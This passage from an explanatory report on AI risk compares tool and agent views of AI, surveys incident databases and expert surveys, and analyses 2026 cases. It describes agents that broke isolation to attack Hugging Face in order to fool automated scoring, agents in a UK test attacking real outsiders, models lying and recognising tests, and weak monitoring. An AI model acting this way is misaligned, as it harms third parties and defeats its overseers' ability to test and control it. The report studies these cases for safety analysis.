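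*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a September 2026 post in which Aaronson says that the Singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology driven by AI, "has already started" but is very unevenly distributed, and that he no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem. Two months later, mathematicians had used AI to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. However, a proof is evidence of what a system can do, and the Second World War argument was about what goals a clever system would have. Aaronson has changed his mind mostly about how capable AI is and how urgently governments should act.

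### Harm that no human intends

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, set out the agent view as a series of steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) and gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. He considered systems that make and carry out plans toward objectives, using a model of the world that includes their own position in it.

| Step | Probability |
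|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

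Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 percent, and Carlsmith soon raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He called the original figure highly unstable, and halving the probability of any one step would halve it. The list is more useful for locating disagreements than for estimating the risk. Aaronson's argument that decent aims might come fairly naturally to an intelligent system bears on the third and fourth steps. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the fifth, because a system that seeks power cannot take much of it if people have limited its access.

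*AI 2027*, a forecast that Scott Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes how such a sequence might end. In a passage that the psychologist Steven Pinker quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a superintelligent AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories, sees the remaining people as an obstacle and kills them with biological weapons. Pinker has doubted such scenarios since at least 2018. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

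In that scenario, only the machine intends for people to die. The developers would still bear some blame, probably for recklessness, but we couldn't estimate the likelihood of such an outcome from what earlier owners did with their tools.

### Conquerors, soldiers, companies and toads

People who hold the agent view therefore turn to the history of agents. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a January 2026 essay written with extensive help from AI, collects cases from many fields to show that worries about superintelligence correspond to "recurring failure modes". Most powerful agents in history were human, and human motives were clearly not enough to make them safe. The precedents therefore also bear on how human-like the motives of a safe AI system would need to be, a question Carlsmith (2025) takes up.

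In 2020 Kokotajlo used the conquistadors to argue that a small force can overthrow a great state without an overwhelming technological advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. But Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies by the end, and smallpox had killed many of the defenders, while Pizarro arrived just after a civil war. Disease does not explain every case, because the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took the port of Malacca in 1511 with little more than a thousand men.

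The part about allies applies well to AI. A system that sought power could offer to help one side in a human conflict, and there would be many conflicts to choose from. The rest applies less well, because the Aztecs had not built the Spaniards, could not test them beforehand and had no control over them comparable to human control of an AI's electricity supply. The famous expeditions are also the ones that succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four are known to have survived.

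Cortés may be a better precedent because of what happened between him and his sponsor, Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba. Velázquez tried to cancel the expedition before it left, but Cortés sailed anyway. In 1520 Velázquez sent Narváez with a larger force to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and recruited most of the men. Velázquez had given Cortés ships and soldiers for a limited task and could not get them back. The same could happen with an AI system that had ambitions like his, but the dispute is over whether training produces such ambitions.

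Mutinies and coups raise the same worry about people who already hold weapons on a ruler's behalf. Egypt's Mamluk soldiers are the closest case to AI because their masters had tried to train them to be loyal. The sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought young slaves, mostly from the steppes north of the Black Sea, and made them his elite troops. After he died, his heir began to favor his own men, and in 1250 the Mamluks killed the heir and took power. Their training had made them loyal to al-Salih and to one another, but not to his dynasty. Developers run a similar risk when they train an AI system on examples of good conduct, because the system may learn something narrower than they meant.

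The Mamluks also had a position to lose, and an AI system would need some comparable stake before it had a reason to rebel. Coups often fail, too. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half failed. Plotters have to find one another in secret, and any of them may reveal the plot. Copies of a single model might find it easier to agree, but their developers can read their messages and so monitor them more closely than a sultan could monitor his guards.

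The English East India Company shows how an organization can outgrow a limited purpose. The Crown chartered it in 1600 to trade, but by 1765 it was collecting taxes in Bengal. It kept collecting them during the famine of 1770, when a very large number of people died there. By 1803 it had a private army of nearly 200,000 men. Letters between London and Calcutta took months, so its directors often learned of a war after it had begun. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Nick Drozd makes a similar link to AI, arguing that nobody has much reason to build a paperclip maximizer, but companies have every reason to want an AI system that maximizes shareholder value.

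This precedent fits AI better than the conquests do in one respect, because the company gained its power gradually from people who profited from giving it more. AI systems could gain access to money and machinery in the same way. But the company's aims were those of its shareholders and staff, so it is an example of greed and weak oversight and does not show that anything nonhuman can have dangerous aims. Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773 but did not end its rule until 1858, and could do so only because the British state remained stronger than the company. The history therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on limiting power, as long as people act before the balance of power changes.

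An introduced species can do harm that nobody intended. In 1935 scientists working for Queensland's sugar industry released cane toads, which they saw as a tool for controlling the beetles that were damaging the crop. The toads ate few of the beetles but multiplied, spread across northern Australia and poisoned native animals that tried to eat them. Nobody could recall them. An AI system that copied itself from one computer to another might be just as hard to remove, and it would spread much faster, though it would need hardware that people own and can switch off. The toads are a good precedent for uncontrolled spread but a poor one for strategy, because they cannot plan around the people trying to get rid of them.

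These cases show that a stronger party can lose control of a weaker one, sometimes permanently. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because people chose them because they ended badly. Armies mostly obey, and most introduced species die out or do little harm.

### What would distinguish an agent from a tool

The choice of reference class affects who should have access to powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that making it widely available would help society defend itself if AI is normal technology, but could release an uncontrollable system if it is not. Restricting it to a few developers might contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power in a few people's hands.

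Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that could count against their view if wrong. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction has barely held, since the best AI systems roughly tied with a team of professional forecasters on questions from the summer of 2026. If it fails, Narayanan and Kapoor will have underestimated how much power AI can give its owner. But an AI system that forecasts superbly could still be a tool, so neither prediction can settle whether AI systems have aims.

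A more direct test would be how a system responds to obstacles. A tool that can't do its job stops or fails haphazardly, while an agent looks for another route to the same end. Strong evidence for an agent would be a system that pursued one end in many different situations, changed its methods whenever people blocked it, and did this against its instructions. The evidence would be stronger still if the system hid what it was doing. A single lie is weaker evidence. Kokotajlo, in an interview quoted by Prospect, says that developers are catching AI systems in lies that neither the systems' instructions nor their training called for. That would fit an agent, but training can reward false answers without anyone noticing, and a system might then lie out of something more like habit. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) already describes that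 year's incidents as AI agents breaking loose.

Aaronson's argument that decent aims tend to come with intelligence can also be tested. If it is right, more capable models should behave better even when developers have put no extra effort into making them do so. If they behave worse, or better only where developers have trained them to, the orthogonality thesis is closer to the truth.

The tool view is harder to confirm than the agent view, because an agent waiting for a better opportunity would look like a tool. Suppose a harmless system passes a safety test 99 percent of the time, and a deceptive one that usually recognizes tests passes 90 percent of the time. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should be only 52 percent confident that the system is harmless after a pass, but 91 percent confident that it is deceptive after a failure. Further passes would strengthen the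 case for harmlessness slowly, and only if the system did not recognize the same tests every time. Better evidence for the tool view would come from systems that could really have gained something by disobeying, did not know anyone was watching, and still did only what their users had asked.

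## What AI's own record shows so far

AI now has its own record, so people studying how it causes harm no longer have to rely entirely on analogies to uranium and leaded gasoline. The record includes both risks that people have described and incidents that have happened, which are easy to confuse because researchers at MIT apply the same labels to both.

### Risks that people have written down

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected the risks named in existing lists and frameworks, and they have kept adding to the collection. By March 2026 it held 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Each risk gets three labels:

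- *Entity* is whether a human or an AI system causes the harm.
- *Intent* is whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- *Timing* is whether the harm arises before or after people start using the system.

A risk that is mixed or unclear on any of these goes under "other". In the latest version, 42 percent of the risks come from AI systems and 38 percent from humans, while intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35 percent. In the first version, which MIT Sloan describes as covering 777 risks from 43 documents, 51 percent came from AI systems and 34 percent from humans, with nearly the same split on intent.

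The tie between intentional and unintentional risks shows only that people who list AI risks give the two kinds about equal space. Each document that describes a risk adds to the count, whether or not the risk has ever happened. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are. People who list risks can also overlook important ones. Only 7 percent of the frameworks covered risks from many AI systems interacting, which turned out to be central to the most discussed AI incident of 2026.

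MIT's "intentional" label also covers more than deliberate harm. It includes any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so it would group murder with a company's decision to sell a product that it expects to injure some customers. On the scale of intent used for nuclear harm, the company's decision counts as accepted harm.

### Incidents that happened

The best-known collection of actual events is the AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit a report. Its editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives its size in March 2026 as 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports. The database publishes MIT's labels for 988 of these incidents, and the table compares those labels with the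 labels for written risks.

| Label | Risks described in documents | Incidents in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, other 21% | AI 71%, human 28%, other 1% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other about 30% | Intentional 42%, unintentional 57%, other 1% |
| Timing | Before use 13%, after 62%, other 25% | Before use 2%, after 97%, other 1% |

The entity label is a poor guide to blame. There are 416 intentional incidents, but only 281 incidents are labeled as caused by humans, so at least 127 must be labeled both "intentional" and "AI", even after allowing for the few under "other". In many of these, a person probably asked for a fake video and an AI system produced it.

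The share of AI incidents classed as intentional has grown a great deal. In an older exercise, the AI Incident Database classed 72 of 100 incidents as accidents, 24 as unclear and only 4 as deliberate or expected. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident overview*, which covers the full database, now puts the intentional share at about half. The initiative's *Incident timeline* shows that this share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to systems that did not work well enough fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. The rise in deliberate harm therefore seems to come largely from deepfakes and the frauds people commit with them.

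A larger count gives a similar picture. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three databases, including an OECD monitor that groups news stories about AI, and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Malicious actors and misuse made up 43 percent, and failures and limitations of AI systems made up 13 percent. These categories describe topics rather than intent, so the figures don't show that malice outnumbers accident by more than three to one. The remaining 44 percent covers subjects such as discrimination, privacy and misinformation, where much of the harm is presumably unintended.

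### Agents fail without an attacker

The trend is the opposite for AI agents in the commercial sense. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogs 199 incidents involving them. For 2025 the catalog has 13 incidents without an attacker and 50 with one. For January to October 2026 it has 77 without an attacker and 59 with one.

The share of incidents without an attacker is even higher in ordinary use, at 62 of the 72 that occurred in the wild. Only 10 of the catalog's 109 attacks happened in the wild, and many of the others are probably demonstrations by security researchers. Since these researchers look for ways to attack products as part of their job, catalogs of this kind can make malice look more common than it is.

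Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) list 487 events in *The Agent Incident Registry*, of which 92 are safety failures with no adversary. They warn that these proportions reflect which events they collected, not the risk in real use. They also examined a widely used set of 1,054 security tests for agents and found that every test involved an attacker. Those tests therefore don't show developers how an agent fails on its own.

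Deepfakes and agents fit the contrast drawn earlier between tools and systems that act. A video generator causes harm mostly when somebody intends it, whereas an agent with access to a company's files can cause harm while doing an ordinary job. If agents take over more work, the share of incidents that are deliberate may stop rising.

### What the counts leave out

Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of those to the database. Laws in the European Union and California require developers to report the most serious incidents to the authorities, but companies seldom volunteer the rest. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to companies' filings with the US securities regulator, the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 percent.

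Some kinds of harm are probably underreported more than others, which would distort the split by intent. Fraud is easier to report because it has a victim who complains and a culprit whom journalists can describe. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that recent reports mostly concern exploitation and other alarming events. Slower harm, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, appears less often. This bias should make the deliberate share look too high. A smaller bias works in the other direction, because successful deceptions go unnoticed.

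Accepted and structural harms are the hardest to find in these databases. Allmendinger and colleagues cite changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Nothing in their account indicates that Google wanted to hurt the outlets, and nothing malfunctioned. They group this case with others that damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Companies left 98 percent of these cases out of their filings, compared with 33 percent of system failures, probably because no single victim can easily sue over them. For the same reason, an incident database covering leaded gasoline would have listed the five deaths at the Bayway refinery but not the harm from exhaust.

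Counts are also a poor guide to severity. Allmendinger and colleagues count each event or continuing episode once, so the loss of readers across a group of newspapers counts the same as a single conversation in which Google's chatbot told a student to die. Severity ratings might help, but people do not agree on them. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on how severe the harm was came to 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language models that do most of the labeling matched the experts' agreed answers about as well as the experts had matched each other, which for severity was not very well.

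Even the overall trend is hard to interpret. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) shows media reports of AI incidents rising from 2020 to August 2026. But according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), AI use has been growing much faster than incidents, so each use may have become safer. That comparison is based on three yearly figures, and its incident index mixes actual harm with misuse that companies stopped. Companies also have good reason not to disclose AI failures in their own offices.

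### Deliberate misuse: two influence campaigns

Four cases from 2026 show the different roles intent can play in harm from AI. The simplest is a pair of influence campaigns. In October, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian operations that combined ChatGPT with older methods. According to the news site The Record, which summarized OpenAI's account, the Russian operators ran a front research center in Latin America, where local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have drawn little attention.

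The operators set out to deceive people, so both campaigns belong at the top of the scale of intent. How much harm they did is much less clear. A forged document that a ministry denies the next day may have no effect, or it may leave many people suspicious of the denial. AI seems to have made such campaigns cheaper to run without changing their nature, since spies ran front organizations and forged documents long before computers. OpenAI could catch these operators only because they used accounts it could inspect. Someone who ran the same campaign on a downloaded model would not appear in any company's report.

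### War and error together: the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek reported that Maven, an AI-enabled military system from Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

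AI's part in the strike is still disputed. Palantir says no evidence shows that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

The attack was deliberate, but the press accounts describe a mistake about what was there. If they are right, the children died through negligence, or through recklessness if somebody disregarded a specific warning. Outdated intelligence could have misled human planners without any AI. But 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, and even with many teams working at once, that pace leaves less time to discover that a file is out of date. AI may therefore have contributed by speeding up the bombing, even if the software worked as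 its makers intended. That role is closer to that of the railway timetables of 1914 than to "misuse" or "malfunction", and in both cases the people who chose the pace can still be blamed.

Minab is by far the deadliest of the four cases, though a database that counts events would give it a single entry.

### Conduct no human wanted: Hugging Face and the British test

In July OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and it meant to keep the agents apart. METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so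 that they could fool it, not to steal the answers to the test, as early reports had assumed. Some of the test's problems were unintentionally impossible to solve. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks.

METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at a single week, and had to rely for much of the analysis on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though METR says it marked any important removals.

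No one at OpenAI wanted the attack, but the company may still be to blame. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI took about a week to learn what its agents had done. The company conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If that is true, OpenAI was negligent, or reckless if its staff knew of the danger. The attack was therefore both a case of misaligned agents and an accident on the company's part, and choosing between the two labels would not help prevent another.

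The second case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose job is to find such dangers. In late July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test of hacking ability. Its *Incident Report* states that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 instances in total, involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

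The testers had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, but they had also made mistakes. They had set up some tasks wrongly, so that these had no apparent solution. Cyber Daily adds that they had not thought it necessary to tell models with alignment training to leave outsiders alone.

In October AISI published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. When the researchers replayed the scenario and told the model its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful, so it does not seem to have acted out of ignorance. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell whether their behavior had improved or they had just become better at recognizing a test.

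Both cases arose under artificial conditions, with impossible tasks and missing safeguards, so they are not a good basis for estimating everyday risk. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Companies will also give agents impossible tasks by mistake in ordinary use. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one.

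These two cases did little harm compared with Minab, and they matter mostly for what they suggest about stronger systems. They are near misses, like the false alarms of the Cold War, except that some of the evidence about what went wrong comes from the agents' own written reasoning.

### What researchers expect

In 2021 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked specialists in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to judge how it had probably happened. The options included a takeover by a single superintelligent system, a gradual loss of influence to systems with the wrong goals, a war that AI had made worse, and other deliberate misuse. The 75 respondents disagreed considerably about which was most likely, and most were quite unsure of their own answers. The survey predates ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest.

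In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues ran a much larger survey, asking 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how concerned they were about various developments over the next thirty years. About 86 percent had substantial or extreme concern about false information such as deepfakes, 79 percent about the manipulation of public opinion, and 73 percent each about dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Most of these are harms that people would cause deliberately.

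The answers about extinction gave a different impression. Researchers asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad gave a median estimate of 5 percent. Others, asked for the chance of the same outcome through human inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10 percent. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. This suggests that the wording of a question can easily double an estimate, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact numbers. Still, the survey as a whole fits the fairly common view that deliberate misuse is more likely to cause harm, while loss of control is more likely to cause extinction.

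A smaller survey suggests why researchers differ. In 2025 Severin Field reported that 111 AI experts fell roughly into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and avoid being switched off. Polls of AI researchers therefore partly measure how many have come across the arguments. All these surveys came before the incidents of 2026.

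More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February. The report divided the risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects, and did not say which was most likely to end in catastrophe. It found ample evidence that criminals use AI for fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images, but little systematic data on how common this is. It noted that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help a novice develop biological weapons. It judged that existing systems lacked the abilities that would lead to a loss of human control but were improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was.

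The report's evidence is thus strongest for misuse. Misuse needs less capable systems, so we would expect this whether or not misuse is the greater danger. The July attack, five months later, makes the disagreement about future systems more urgent. It did not refute the report's judgment about existing systems, since OpenAI regained control.

### Why a mild record may not mean safe systems

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, which could be because developers have made it safe or because it is not yet able to cause one. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but it based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently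 ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

The reason for the low risk matters because safeguards and good training might carry over to the next model, but limited ability will not. Every developer is trying to make its models more capable. Amodei's argument about lone attackers has the same form. In both cases, the past record gives limited reassurance because a lack of ability kept harm low, and that ability is now increasing.

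The record is also short. If the chance of an AI catastrophe had been an alarming 5 percent in each of the four years since ChatGPT's release, the world would still have had about an 81 percent chance of getting through all four without one.

METR had access to examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
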